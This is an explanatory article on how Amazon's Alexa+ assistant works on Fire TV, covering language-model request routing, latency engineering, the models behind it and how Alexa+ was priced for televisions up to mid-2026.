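# Amazon makes Alexa+ free on Fire TV without Prime (August 2026)

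## Alexa, Fire TV and Prime before the new assistant

Alexa+ is a voice assistant that Amazon builds on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. Fire TV is Amazon's television software and the sticks, boxes and television sets that run it. On 19 August 2026, Amazon made Alexa+ free on compatible Fire TV devices in the United States. Until then, anyone who wanted it on a television had to pay for Prime, Amazon's membership scheme, or for a separate subscription at $19.99 a month.

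Amazon launched Prime in 2005 and both Fire TV and the original Alexa in 2014, all before Alexa+.

### How the original Alexa handled a request

The original Alexa went on sale in November 2014 inside the Echo, a speaker with microphones that could pick up a voice from across a room. Sai Rupanagudi of the Alexa product team recalls about 13 "skills" at launch, all of them Amazon's own, in an automatic transcript from the annual conference of Amazon's cloud business (Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). A skill is a set of commands for one purpose, such as playing music or converting ounces to grams. Amazon later let outside developers write skills too, and *Just ASK* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) counted more than 25,000 by November 2017.

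All of them turned a spoken sentence into an action in much the same way. Rohit Prasad, then Alexa's head scientist, described the steps in Amazon's *How our scientists are making Alexa smarter*. Suppose, for example, that a viewer wants to "watch a popular comedy".

Someone speaking to an Echo or a Fire TV Cube has to say "Alexa" first, as Dummies' *Watch Movies and TV Shows with Alexa and Fire TV* (2020) advises. With a remote control, they hold down the microphone button instead. A program on the device listens for the wake word, and the speech that follows it goes to Amazon's data centres, where speech recognition software turns the sound into text and works out when the speaker has finished. The result is a string of four words that has not yet been matched to an action.

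The next stage sorts the words. Amazon researchers Kim, Kim and colleagues describe the usual method in *A Scalable Neural Shortlisting-Reranking Approach for Large-Scale Domain Classification* (2018). The software assigns the request to a domain, meaning a subject area such as weather or music. Then it picks an intent, the particular thing the speaker wants done, and labels the words that carry the details, which engineers call slots. Han, Long and colleagues give the example "find recent comedies by james cameron" in *Spoken Language Understanding for Conversational AI* (2022). The domain is movies, the intent is to find a movie, and the three slots hold a date (recent), a genre (comedies) and a director (James Cameron). "Find" and "by" get no slot label.

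Kumar and colleagues compare an intent to a function and its slots to the values passed to it. People wrote the intents by hand. For a horoscope skill, a developer would define one intent, list its slots (a star sign and a date), and write a few sample sentences with gaps for the slots. Amazon's software then built two matchers from the samples. One recognised the listed sentences with certainty, while the other used statistics to recognise phrasings the developer had not thought of.

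Users of the original Alexa could vary their wording a good deal, but Alexa had to match every sentence to a predefined command, with predefined kinds of details.

Sometimes a request fitted several commands. Kim and colleagues give the example of "play michael jackson". A quick first pass ranks classical music first, then pop music, then video. A second pass uses more evidence and moves pop music to the top, because the pop music domain can label "michael jackson" as a singer and this user often plays pop.

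When a viewer asked to watch something on Fire TV, Alexa sent a command called SearchAndPlay. Amazon's guide for app developers, last revised in June 2021, lists 19 kinds of detail the command could include, such as title, actor, director, genre, season, sports team and picture resolution. For "Watch a popular comedy", the genre would be set to comedy and a popularity marker to "true". If the viewer said "show me" instead of "watch", Alexa would send a related command, designed to display search results without playing anything.

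In the last step, the streaming app acted on the command. For "watch Interstellar", the command included an identifier from the app's own catalogue, so the app could start that film. For "a popular comedy", it included no title. Under Amazon's guide, the app could then start a popular comedy, pick one at random from a top ten, or open a page of results. On this route, the old assistant did not really recommend anything when the request was vague, but put the request into a standard format and passed it to the app.

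### Why "something like that but newer" failed

Suppose the comedy is a dry heist film from 1994, and the viewer asks for "something like that but newer". A friend would easily understand the request, but nearly every word of it was hard for the original Alexa to interpret.

The original Alexa could handle some follow-up questions that depended on earlier parts of a conversation. One setting, described in Amazon Science's *How Alexa knows when you're talking to her*, let a customer ask about the weather and then say "How about tomorrow?" without repeating the wake word. To interpret such a question, Alexa had to carry details over from the earlier one. *Contextual Slot Carryover for Disparate Schemas* (Naik, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a user who asks for the weather in San Francisco and then for Mexican restaurants nearby. The second request names no city, so the software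 has to carry over "san francisco" and relabel it, because the weather and restaurant domains used different names for a place.

Deciding which details to carry over from earlier turns was hard. When Naik and colleagues copied every detail from the most recent turn, only 17% of what they copied belonged in the new request. Of the details their neural network carried over, 78% were right when both requests were in the same domain, and 62% were right when the user had moved to another domain. That still leaves many conversations with a wrong detail in them.

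Even perfect copying would not have met the request about the heist film. The software could carry over "comedy" and "popular", but none of the 19 kinds of detail in Amazon's guide expresses resemblance to another title. It therefore had no way to pass on "like", or whatever the viewer enjoyed about the film, such as its dryness or its plot. It could only approximate "newer", because the guide's detail for recency has just two values, NEW and OLD, and a film from 2005 is newer than one from 1994 without being new. The best command available would have been a search for new, popular comedies, which is not what the viewer asked for.

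The guide covers what Alexa sent to streaming apps, and Amazon may have had other tricks inside its own search. Still, the difficulty looks general. Amazon could have added a twentieth kind of detail for resemblance, and then somebody would have asked for something shorter, or less gloomy, or fit to watch with a grandmother. Long lists also brought trouble of their own. Kim and colleagues tested one setting with 20 domains and another with 1,500, the larger one containing 6,991 intents and 2,845 slots. Their quick first pass put the right domain on top about 96% of the time in the small setting and 81% in the large one. (Some of that drop comes from overlap, since the large setting could have several domains for recipes or taxis.)

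Users mostly coped by learning how to talk to the older Alexa. In Kazuya's transcript, Rupanagudi says "you had to phrase things a certain way". HotHardware's *Your Fire TV Is Getting Amazon's Supercharged Alexa For Free* describes it more harshly, as dependent on precise keywords and direct titles. That slightly understates what it could do, since "a popular comedy" names no title, but it is a fair description of how people got used to talking to it.

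### Language models and tokens

A large language model can interpret a sentence without a list of intents. It processes text as tokens, the units it reads and produces, which are often parts of words. For example, it might read "newer" as "new" followed by "er". To write an answer, the model uses all the tokens so far to calculate how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers train the model by running it on large amounts of text and gradually adjusting it so that its predictions improve.

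This helps with the heist film because the earlier conversation can be part of the text that the model reads, which gives "that" something to refer to. Nobody has to define a slot for resemblance, because the training text is full of people comparing films. But every token of an answer takes another round of calculation, and the Alexa engineer Luu Tran told the same conference audience that producing tokens took vastly longer than reading them. A stream of text also can't start a film or dim a lamp unless something connects it to the software that does, and much of Amazon's work on Alexa+ went into that problem.

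### Fire TV

Fire TV does for a television roughly what Android does for a phone. It supplies the home screen, runs streaming services' apps, and searches across them. It does not supply most of the programmes, and many of the apps need separate subscriptions.

The cheapest way to get Fire TV is a Fire TV Stick, a small device that plugs into a television. The Fire TV Cube is a box that does the same job and also listens for the wake word, so the viewer doesn't need the remote. Fire TV also comes built into televisions. Amazon released the first of its own in 2021, according to TV Technology's *Amazon Passes 250 Million Fire TV Devices Sold, Expands Lineup*. It gave its own-brand sets the name Ember in 2026. Other manufacturers, among them Hisense, Panasonic, TCL and Xiaomi, also sell televisions with Fire TV built in. Not all of this hardware can run Alexa+, and Amazon keeps a list of the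 devices that can.

The most commonly cited figure for the size of the Fire TV family is a sales total, which is a poor guide to how many people a free assistant could reach. Amazon (2026) reports that customers around the world "have purchased over 300 million Fire TV devices". Amazon had earlier reported 200 million sold, counting both streaming players and televisions, and TV Technology later reported 250 million sold since the launch in 2014. These totals include devices that people have since thrown away, and they count a household that bought three devices three times. The 300 million also covers every country where Amazon sells the devices, while the offer of August 2026 applied only to the United States. The number of Fire TV devices in use there must be well below 300 million, but it can't be calculated from the sales total.

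### Prime, and what a feature can be tied to

Prime is a paid membership best known for fast, free delivery. In the United States it costs $14.99 a month or $139 a year, and Consumer Reports calculates that paying annually saves about $40. Young adults and students pay $7.49 a month, and people who receive certain kinds of government assistance pay $6.99. Prime also includes the Prime Video streaming service, music, photo storage, books, games and a membership of the meal delivery service Grubhub. The appeal is that one payment covers many services, and Amazon can add more without charging separately for them.

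Amazon can also remove benefits from Prime. Membership has cost $139 a year since February 2022, when the price rose from $119, but Money Talks News' *Prime Still Costs $139. But Here Are 6 Perks Amazon Took Away* (2026) lists benefits that Amazon has removed since then. In January 2024 Amazon put advertisements into Prime Video and charged $2.99 a month to remove them. In April 2026 it moved 4K, the sharpest picture quality, from the standard membership to an add-on that now costs $4.99 a month.

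The 4K change shows the difference between selling a feature with a device and selling it with a membership. A Fire TV Stick 4K Max can still show 4K because that ability came with the hardware. Watching Prime Video in 4K came with the membership, and ordinary members lost it when Amazon changed the terms. A membership feature is tied to the member and lasts only as long as the payments and the terms do. Anyone using the stick, including a guest or a second-hand buyer, gets the features built into it without a monthly charge.

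*Amazon quietly hiked prices on Echo, Fire TV, Kindle, and eero overnight* (Herrera, 2026) reported in August that the Fire TV Stick HD had gone up from $34.99 to $39.99, and the 4K Max from $59.99 to $84.99. Even after the increase, the HD stick was a one-time purchase that cost less than three months of Prime.

The line is less clear with a voice assistant, because most of the work happens in Amazon's data centres. The owner of a stick depends on Amazon to keep those running, and Amazon bears a small cost for every request, even years after the sale. Amazon accepted that cost with the original Alexa, which came with the device and required no subscription. But when it announced the general release of Alexa+ in the United States in 2026, it set the price at $19.99 a month, with no extra charge for Prime members.

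## How Amazon rebuilt Alexa around language models, from February 2025

Amazon announced Alexa+ at an event in New York on 26 February 2025. It had already announced a version of Alexa with generative AI in September 2023, and planned to release a test version in early 2024. Fortune (2025) reports that the launch slipped by about a year because the software wasn't ready. Some early testers found it worse than ChatGPT, and others found it long-winded. Part of the problem was that language models often state falsehoods confidently.

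Errors mattered more in Alexa than in a chatbot because Alexa also had to operate people's homes. By then there were more than 600 million Alexa devices, and their owners expected their music, lights and routines to keep working. In Kazuya's transcript of the 2025 conference, Rupanagudi gives the example of someone saying "it looks dark in here". Most people would look for a light switch, but a language model might first write out several thoughts about what the remark means and then try to turn on a lamp that doesn't exist.

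### From a sentence to an action

The language model operates other software through APIs. An API is a defined way for one program to request an action from another, such as starting a film or dimming a lamp. Amazon organised these APIs into "experts", defined as "groups of systems, capabilities, APIs, and instructions" for particular types of task (Amazon, 2025). One expert might handle reminders and another lights. Together, the experts connect Alexa+ to tens of thousands of services and devices.

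Tran, the Alexa engineer, explained the sequence with a request that Rupanagudi had made at home. Rupanagudi has a camera pointed at his dog's food bowl, and he asked Alexa to let him know whenever nobody had fed her by noon. The language model first chooses an expert, and the reminder, notification and calendar experts all look plausible. Next it chooses one of that expert's APIs, such as the one that creates a reminder. Then it identifies the parameters the API needs and finds a value for each: the time, the condition, how often to check, whom to notify and what the message should be. Other software calls the API, and Alexa answers.

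The table below shows this sequence for a viewer who says "Recommend me a top-rated thriller" to a Fire TV. The sequence comes from Amazon, but most of the film details are inferences.

| Step | The thriller request | What Amazon has described | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an expert | The expert for films and series | The model routes a request to an expert | That finding films has an expert of its own |
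| Choose an API | A search for titles | The model picks one of the expert's APIs | That searching and playing use separate APIs |
| Fill in the parameters | Genre: thriller; order: highest rated first | The model supplies the parameters and their values | These particular parameters |
| Act | The search returns a list of films | Alexa+ can build a structured search from a casual request | That it does this for films much as it does for shopping |
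| Answer | Alexa names a film | Alexa+ can base an answer on information it has just looked up | How it picks the first title to offer |

The evidence for the search step is a shopping example from Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, in All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025). A customer casually asks for rustic white picture frames of a certain size, and Alexa+ builds a structured search from the request and keeps the context while the customer refines it. Searching for a highly rated thriller is a similar task.

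Suppose Alexa offers *The Silence of the Lambs*, from 1991, and the viewer says "something newer". The original Alexa could only mark such a request as NEW or OLD. For Alexa+, Tran's team put past conversations into the prompt, the text the model receives. This lets the model keep "thriller" and "top-rated", and because the prompt also contains the offered title, the model can search for films released after 1991. Using the date this way is an inference, and it can still miss what the viewer meant. A thriller from 1994 is newer than *The Silence of the Lambs*, but it probably isn't what the viewer wants.

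Vogels explains that this design also lets outside developers provide an API for their service and have Amazon's models interpret speech, instead of writing sample sentences. For companies without a suitable API, Amazon added software that navigates a website as a person would. In one of Amazon's examples, Alexa+ uses the Thumbtack website to find someone to fix an oven, logs in and arranges the repair.

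It is less clear how well Alexa+ handles several actions at once. Amazon's technical post of February 2025 describes it making several API calls in a row, so that one request books a restaurant table and texts a friend about the plan. But Bonggolto (2026), citing a Business Insider report in *Amazon's next Alexa upgrade could handle complex tasks*, writes that Alexa+ lacks the ability of an unreleased project, Moonraker, to complete several connected tasks from one request. Alexa+ may handle only a limited number of combinations, such as booking a table and texting a friend, since Amazon would have little need for Moonraker if Alexa+ could already combine any tasks reliably.

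### Why an early mistake spoils the rest

Tran thinks choosing the expert is probably the most important and most difficult step, because later steps can hardly make up for a wrong choice. If the model sends the thriller request to a shopping expert, the user may get a well-reviewed paperback instead of something to watch, even if every later step works perfectly.

Small error rates also add up. Tran counts four things the model has to select: the expert, the API, the parameters and their values. Suppose that it gets each one right 95% of the time, provided that the earlier ones were right. (The 95% is only an illustration, since Tran gave no figures.) The chance of getting all four right is then

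0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

so almost one request in five goes wrong somewhere. To get the whole sequence right 95% of the time, Amazon would need about 98.7% at every step.

This is a little harsh for television, where some mistakes are mild. A viewer who asks for a thriller and gets a crime drama may well watch it, but being close doesn't help when Alexa turns on the wrong lamp or books the wrong ticket.

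### What to put in the prompt

Early on, the engineers tried to raise accuracy by putting examples in the prompt, each pairing something a customer might say with the API call it should lead to. This helped at first, because the models were weaker then and the examples showed them how to use an API. But as the engineers kept adding examples to fix bugs, accuracy began to fall.

Tran gives several reasons. With so many examples, the model followed particular cases too closely and was more likely to overlook what mattered in a long prompt, much of which was irrelevant. An example that fixed one bug could also contradict an example that fixed another. In a hypothetical case, an engineer might pair "find me a good thriller" with an audiobook search because a customer in a car had wanted an audiobook, which would make it harder for somebody on a sofa to find a film.

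Household facts in the prompt caused similar trouble. When a customer says "turn on the lights", the model needs a list of the lamps in the house, but including that list with a music request made the model handle the music less accurately. Tran compares the work to squeezing a balloon, because fixing the lights would cause a problem somewhere else.

The team eventually removed many of the examples and redesigned the APIs so that the model could tell what they were for without being shown. Tran found that obvious instructions in the prompt, such as a sentence explaining that an API called "create reminder" creates reminders, lowered accuracy.

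Other AI agents have this problem too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns against describing hundreds or thousands of tools in one prompt, because the descriptions use up tokens and make the model worse at choosing between them. One remedy in the guide is to compare the request with every tool's description and put only the few closest matches in the prompt. Amazon's division into experts may have a similar effect, because once the model has chosen an expert for films, the next prompt can leave out the API for dimming lamps. That is an inference, though, and the division wouldn't help with the first step, when the model still has to choose among all the experts.

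### Making it fast

Tran recalls that once the engineers had made Alexa as accurate as they wanted, "everything was so slow". People will wait a while for a chatbot to type, but they expect a lamp to come on almost immediately. Rupanagudi wanted Alexa to acknowledge the speaker within a couple of seconds, even for a complicated request like the one about Daisy.

The team began with methods engineers had used long before language models. One was to make independent API calls in parallel. For the thriller, Alexa could look up ratings while it checked which streaming services the household used. Another was prefetching, or loading information before anyone asks for it. When Alexa detects its wake word, it starts looking up the customer's account and the device's time zone, in case the customer asks about the weather.

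The team also used streaming, which here means processing a sentence while the customer is still speaking. After "let me know when", Alexa can start using the reminder expert without waiting for the rest. Streaming would probably help less with "Recommend me a top-rated thriller", because until the last word the customer could be asking for a restaurant or a vacuum cleaner.

These methods helped, but the language model remained the slowest part, mainly because of the time it took to write tokens. Tran said writing a token took several orders of magnitude longer than reading one, at least with the models Amazon was using.

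The difference arises because all the tokens of a prompt exist before the model starts, so the chips can process them side by side, while the model has to write its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips have to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers that developers set during training, from memory again, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. If a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer has 50, the model might process the whole prompt in one pass and then need roughly 50 more for the answer. The prompt pass involves more arithmetic than any of the others, but the time it takes is spread over 1,000 tokens.

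#### Writing less

This meant that letting the model reason in writing slowed its responses. Developers can ask a model to "think out loud" before it acts, a technique known as chain of thought. For the thriller, it might write that the viewer wants a film, that the film expert looks suitable, and that the next step is a search. This can improve accuracy, and it helps engineers find out why something went wrong. But if the model writes 60 tokens of reasoning before a 20-token API call, it has to produce four times as many tokens before anything happens. Tran advised using written reasoning during development and turning it off in the live system.

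According to Tran, the greatest gain came from using the language model fewer times per request. Each additional selection may require another round of reading and writing, so the engineers combined sequences of small APIs into larger ones. For the thriller, separate APIs might find films in a genre, fetch their ratings and sort them. A single API could do all three and return a finished list, so the model would write only one call. This should also improve accuracy. If two selections replace four, and each is still right 95% of the time, the chance of success rises from 81% to about 90%. But if the larger API is much harder to use, the model will make more mistakes when filling it in.

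#### Reading less

The model still took some time to read the prompt, much of which was the same for every request. The repeated text described Alexa, listed the experts the model could use and explained how it should behave. Prompt caching saves the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed, so it doesn't have to process that text again. Most model suppliers now offer this, but Tran says it wasn't available when his team began, so Amazon had to develop it with its cloud business and its model suppliers.

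With prompt caching, the order of the text matters because the intermediate result for each token depends on all the tokens before it. A change near the beginning makes every later result unusable. Putting the customer's name near the bottom instead of at the top, for example, lets the model reuse almost everything rather than process nearly the whole prompt again for each customer. The team therefore put the most stable text first and whatever changed towards the end.

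This had a drawback, because the models gave slightly more weight to instructions near the end of the prompt. The viewer's latest words, such as "something newer", belong at the end for both reasons. But general rules hardly ever change, so they belong at the beginning, where the model may give them less weight.

They also shortened the prompt. Databases use long identifiers to tell millions of items apart, but a model can refer to an item with fewer characters. Alexa+ can replace a long identifier with a short one before the model reads it and restore the original afterwards. In a list of thrillers, for example, each film's catalogue code might become a single digit. Tran calls this minification. Minification also helps with caching, because identifiers that differ between customers would otherwise make identical requests look different. The saving depends on how the model divides text into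 tokens, which can change even between versions of the same model.

The engineers also shortened the written instructions, sometimes by asking a language model how to make them clearer in fewer words. Tran calls this instruction tuning, although in AI research the term usually means training a model to follow instructions.

#### Guessing ahead

Smaller models usually run faster than larger ones but make more mistakes. With speculative execution, Alexa+ sends a request to both a small model and a large one. It starts acting on the small model's answer while it waits for the large model's. If the answers differ, Alexa+ discards the early work and uses the large model's answer.

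Suppose, using invented times, that the small model takes 0.2 seconds to choose a film search, the larger model takes 0.6 seconds, and the search takes 0.5 seconds. If Alexa+ waited for the larger model before searching, the results would arrive after 1.1 seconds. If it starts the search on the small model's guess, they can arrive after 0.7 seconds, by which time the larger model has confirmed the choice. If the guess was wrong, the viewer still waits 1.1 seconds, and Amazon has paid for an unnecessary search.

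Because Alexa could guess wrong, Tran's rule was to act early only through APIs whose effects were harmless or easy to undo. Alexa can search for thrillers and discard the list without the viewer noticing, but starting the wrong film or turning on a lamp in a bedroom where somebody is asleep would disturb people.

Tran didn't give response times before and after these changes, so the talk doesn't show how much time each one saved. *From Demo to Production*, by three other Amazon engineers, Mehta, Joshi and Sivashunmugam, draws on their work on video search for the launch of Alexa+ on Fire TV and Echo. They argue that how long a customer will wait depends on how hard the request looks to the customer, and that the same impression determines how good an answer the customer demands. If that is right, a viewer who names a film will expect it at once, but may allow Alexa a little longer to recommend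 a thriller. Some requests are much harder than they look, such as "something newer", which requires Alexa to work out what the viewer is comparing, and with what.

### Consistent actions and current answers

A language model can respond differently to the same words because it often picks its next token from several likely ones. This makes conversation less repetitive, but it is a problem for tasks that have to work every time. Tran's examples of such tasks were turning on lights, booking tickets and playing the right music on the right speaker.

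As the team made Alexa+ faster and more accurate, it also became "more and more robotic", and the engineers had to restore some of the variety. If a customer says "Alexa, I'm bored", Alexa may suggest music one time and return to an earlier conversation about holidays the next. The thriller request needs both variety and accuracy. A viewer who asks on two evenings might like to hear about two different films, but once they have chosen one, Alexa has to start that film.

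Consistency also depends on having the right facts in the prompt. Tran warns that a model could invent 67 speakers in a house that has five, then send music to one that doesn't exist, so the customer hears nothing. The engineers had to keep adjusting which facts they included, because leaving out the speakers could cause this sort of mistake and including everything would bring back the earlier problems with long prompts.

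Some facts can't come from the model because they became true after its training ended. For these, Amazon uses grounding, which means basing an answer on information from outside the model. In the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant material and adds it to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from that material. For news, Amazon arranged to use material from the Associated Press, Reuters, *The Washington Post* and more than 200 other outlets.

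Grounding would matter a good deal for a request like "something newer". A model might have learned plenty about *The Silence of the Lambs* from its training text but nothing about a thriller that came out last month, and it couldn't tell from that text which streaming services have a film today. Alexa+ therefore needs a current catalogue to answer the request well, though Amazon's February 2025 account of grounding dealt with news, not films. The answer could still be wrong, because the catalogue may contain a mistake or the model may add a detail that isn't there.

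The prompt includes instructions to behave safely, but Tran says his team "just didn't trust the models" to follow them every time. The team also added separate checks for unsafe material in the text going into the models and the text coming out.

### Which models Alexa+ uses

Tran's team decided early on to use several models. At first this was necessary because the available models had different weaknesses and the engineers needed to be able to replace them. Later the team found it could keep several in the live system and send each request to a suitable one. The team runs the models through Bedrock, an Amazon cloud service that offers models from different companies, and can switch between them while Alexa is in use.

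Some requests don't need a language model, such as "Alexa, stop" and questions about a document. For example, a parent can email Alexa a PDF of a child's school timetable and later ask when the homework is due. A language model could answer, but Alexa would first have to work out whether the timetable was relevant and then include it in the prompt. Amazon found that a smaller, specialized model could answer these questions.

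Choosing between so many models is difficult. Sending every request to all of them and using the fastest or most accurate answer would take a lot of computing capacity. Tran says Amazon uses a combination of methods, but doesn't give the rules. A viewer's first request for a thriller might go to one model and "something newer" to another, but Amazon hasn't said whether this happens.

At the February 2025 announcement, Amazon named two families of language models behind Alexa+: its own Nova models and Claude, from the AI company Anthropic, in which Amazon had agreed to invest about $8 billion. *Next-Generation Personal Assistant*, an undated page on the website of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also names both.

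Accounts of how Nova and Claude divided the work conflicted from the start. In February 2025, a CNBC story on NBC Miami's website cited sources who said Claude had handled the more complex tasks in Amazon's New York presentation. Amazon called this false and said Nova had handled over 70% of conversations. That percentage alone doesn't show which model handled the harder tasks. If most conversations were about timers and the weather, Nova could have handled 70% of them while Claude did much of the difficult work.

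The exact model versions weren't public either. Anthropic's *Claude and Alexa+* confirms that Claude models help power the assistant and that teams from the two companies worked together for a year. But neither company would name the model when VentureBeat asked, according to a repost of its article, Kowatek's *Rebuilding Alexa*. Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, said that Claude 3.0 models would have struggled to use so many tools at once, which suggests that Amazon needed a newer model.

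Amazon seems to have shifted towards its own models since then. TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026) summarises documents from late 2025 to early 2026 that Business Insider obtained. They show Amazon trying to reduce costs by moving Alexa+ requests from Claude to its own models and using more caching. However, in June 2026, The Next Web's *Amazon seeks cheaper AI alternatives as Anthropic shifts to token-based pricing* (2026) still described Alexa as relying heavily on Claude.

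Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, reported in July that Amazon was giving up most of its main Nova models, including Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas. It planned to concentrate on one new frontier model, intended to compete with the most capable models available, and to present it at re:Invent later in the year. Canvas makes images and Reel makes video, so Alexa+ could probably recommend films without either. But if any part of Alexa+ depended on another of the discontinued models, Amazon would have to replace that part. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, wrote on 2 December that the announcements at re:Invent showed Amazon still wanted to do more in AI than supply infrastructure.

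As of early December 2026, it is publicly known that Alexa+ uses Nova and Claude models, but not which current versions or how the work is divided between them. Alexa+ may also come to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) announced in February that it and Amazon would develop customised models for Amazon's customer-facing applications. Alexa+ would fit that description, but Amazon had declined to specify which applications when Axios' *Amazon's OpenAI deal could reshape how you shop* (2026) appeared the same day.

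## Alexa+ on the television with Prime or a subscription, September 2025 to July 2026

On 30 September 2025, Amazon announced new Fire TV devices and presented Alexa+ as one of their main attractions. The televisions started at $159.99 for the 2-Series, $329.99 for the 4-Series and $479.99 for the Omni QLED Series. The Fire TV Stick 4K Select cost $39.99. Amazon began taking orders that day and planned to start shipping in October.

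Alexa+ came with all the new televisions and some other Fire TV devices, including certain Panasonic and Hisense sets, but Amazon promised only that the stick would "soon support" it. Some buyers may have missed this. Smith (2025), in *Amazon Fire TV Gets Smarter with Alexa+ AI Upgrade*, called the stick the easiest way to try the assistant and expected Alexa+ on every new device at launch. The stick ran Vega, a new Amazon operating system that replaced Android. Amazon listed Alexa+, Xbox games and its own game service, Luna, as still to come, so it had probably not finished adapting its software to Vega.

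Buyers would need Prime or the separate subscription to use Alexa+ on the new televisions, as Thurrott's *Amazon Announces New Fire TVs Smart TVs and Fire TV Stick* explained.

### What a viewer could ask for

One of Amazon's suggestions was to ask for a show like the one you binged last weekend. The original Alexa could not pass that sort of request, such as "something like that but newer", to a streaming app.

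Smith describes how she and her boyfriend often finish a series, scroll through one app after another, and end up consulting a handwritten list of friends' suggestions. With Alexa+, she could say that she had just finished *Slow Horses* and loved it, and ask what to watch next. Alexa would search her streaming services and suggest titles based on the conversation and her viewing history. She could then ask for something funny, under an hour, or only one season long, without repeating the wake word.

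Some of those requests are much easier than others. A catalogue can list the number of seasons and the episode length, so Alexa only has to filter by them. It can also label a series as a comedy, though people disagree about what is funny. "Loved it" is the hardest to interpret because Smith might have loved the spies, the jokes or the lead actor, and each would lead to a different series.

Once the viewer had chosen a title, Alexa could open it in Prime Video, Netflix, HBO Max or another service. During a film, the viewer could ask about an actor's background, the soundtrack or the filming locations. Alexa could give sports scores and player statistics, and find live games on services such as Sling TV and Fubo. It could also show video from a doorbell camera or holiday photos on the screen.

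Smith saw some of this demonstrated on stage, where a Fire TV showed a team's live score, statistics and highlights within seconds. Amazon could choose and rehearse those requests, so the demonstration is good evidence that the features existed but weaker evidence of how they would work in people's homes.

### Finding a single scene

In the same demonstration, a presenter asked for a particular moment in *Ready Player One*, and the film appeared at that scene. Amazon launched the feature for customers in December 2025, letting them describe a moment in a Prime Video film and have Fire TV play from there.

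Amazon has published an outline of how this works. Alexa+ first identifies the film, even if the viewer hasn't named it. It then looks for the right moment using the film's captions and software that interprets the pictures, which Amazon calls "visual understanding". Both go through X-Ray, the Prime Video feature that shows viewers which actors and music are in a scene. From these, the software works out who is present, what is happening and how it fits into the plot. The feature runs on Bedrock and uses several language models, including Nova and Claude.

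Amazon's sample requests help show why the software needs more than one kind of evidence. In one, the viewer asks for the scene where Joshua says, "shall we play a game?" The request doesn't mention *WarGames*, but a language model could probably recognise the film from the name and the line. Captions are timed to the dialogue, so if the software finds the line there, it also has a place to start the film.

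That method wouldn't do much for the boulder chase in *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, another of Amazon's examples, because nobody has to say "boulder" while running away from one. The software needs to know what is on the screen. The "card scene" in *Love Actually* is harder still. A man stands at a door and holds up handwritten cards without speaking, and "the card scene" is what people call it afterwards. Here a language model may help because its training text includes people discussing the film. (Amazon hasn't explained which kind of evidence settles which request, so these are guesses about its own examples.)

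Amazon said the collection contained thousands of films and "tens of thousands of indexed scenes". The word "indexed" suggests that the software had analysed the scenes in advance and only had to match a request to a stored description, which would explain how it could answer in seconds. The index may also have left out many scenes. If the collection had, say, 5,000 films and 50,000 scenes, it would average ten scenes per film, and most films have many more than that. Famous moments would probably be in the index, but a short conversation in a car park might not be.

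Scene search worked only with Prime Video, although Smith wrote that viewers wouldn't need to remember which service a film was on. The film also had to be included with Prime, or the viewer had to have rented or bought it from Prime Video. So somebody who paid $19.99 a month for Alexa+ and didn't have Prime could use scene search only on films they had paid for separately.

Amazon promised in September 2025, and again in December, to add television series "soon". In June 2026 it still described the feature as a way to find scenes in films.

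### The terms of February 2026

Until February 2026, Alexa+ in the United States was in Early Access, a trial programme that customers asked to join. On 4 February, Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the country on three sets of terms.

Prime members got unlimited use of Alexa+ at no extra charge on Echo speakers, Fire TV and other Alexa devices, on Alexa.com and in the Alexa phone app. People without Prime could get the same access for $19.99 a month through the Alexa+ Standard Plan. Amazon said both options covered the whole household.

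The third option was a free text chat on the website and in the app, with a usage limit that Amazon wouldn't disclose. Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa and Echo, called the limits "great" and "generous" in an interview with TechCrunch (Perez, 2026, *Alexa+, Amazon’s AI assistant, is now available to everyone in the U.S*, preserved in a repost). Amazon told Perez that the limits were mainly meant to prevent abuse.

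In a help page that was still current in May 2026, *General Questions about Alexa+*, Amazon told customers that "there's no free experience for Alexa+ on devices (Echo and Fire TV)". Someone without Prime could type questions to Alexa+ on a phone for free, but could use only the original Alexa for free on the television. People who had upgraded to Alexa+ could go back to the original, though Amazon couldn't tell Perez how long it would allow this.

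Some later coverage confuses these dates and terms. Engadget's *Amazon's Alexa+ AI assistant is now free for anyone*, from August 2026, says Amazon unveiled the assistant "in February this year", but Amazon announced it in February 2025 and released it generally in February 2026. PPC Land (2026) wrongly dates the unveiling to August 2025. TechRadar's *Amazon just gave users a valuable upgrade* gets the year of the announcement right but says at the start that Alexa+ had "always required a Prime membership", then later mentions the $19.99 subscription, which didn't require one.

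### Why few people had reason to subscribe

TechRadar's mistake is understandable, because there seems to have been little reason to buy the subscription. The table compares the subscription with the ways of paying for Prime, using Amazon's listed US prices.

| Plan | Price per month | Twelve monthly payments | Price if paid yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ Standard Plan | $19.99 | $239.88 | None listed |
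| Prime | $14.99 | $179.88 | $139 |
| Prime for Young Adults (ages 18–24 and college students) | $7.49 | $89.88 | $69 |
| Prime Access (for people who receive certain government assistance) | $6.99 | $83.88 | None listed |

Over a year, the Alexa+ subscription cost $100.88 more than Prime, which included Alexa+ as well as deliveries, films, music and other benefits. For students, the subscription cost more than three times as much as Prime.

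At these prices, Prime was a cheaper way to get Alexa+ than the subscription, however long a person wanted it. Someone who wanted it for only one month could pay $14.99 for Prime and then cancel, spending $5 less than a subscriber.

The subscription also looks expensive compared with the hardware, especially for a viewer who only wanted help choosing a film. Two months cost $39.98, a cent less than the Fire TV Stick 4K Select cost at launch.

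Anyone who chose the subscription had therefore passed up Prime at a lower price. Some may have wanted to spend less at Amazon or objected to Prime for another reason, and others may not have compared the prices. The price difference suggests there were few such subscribers, but Amazon has published no count.

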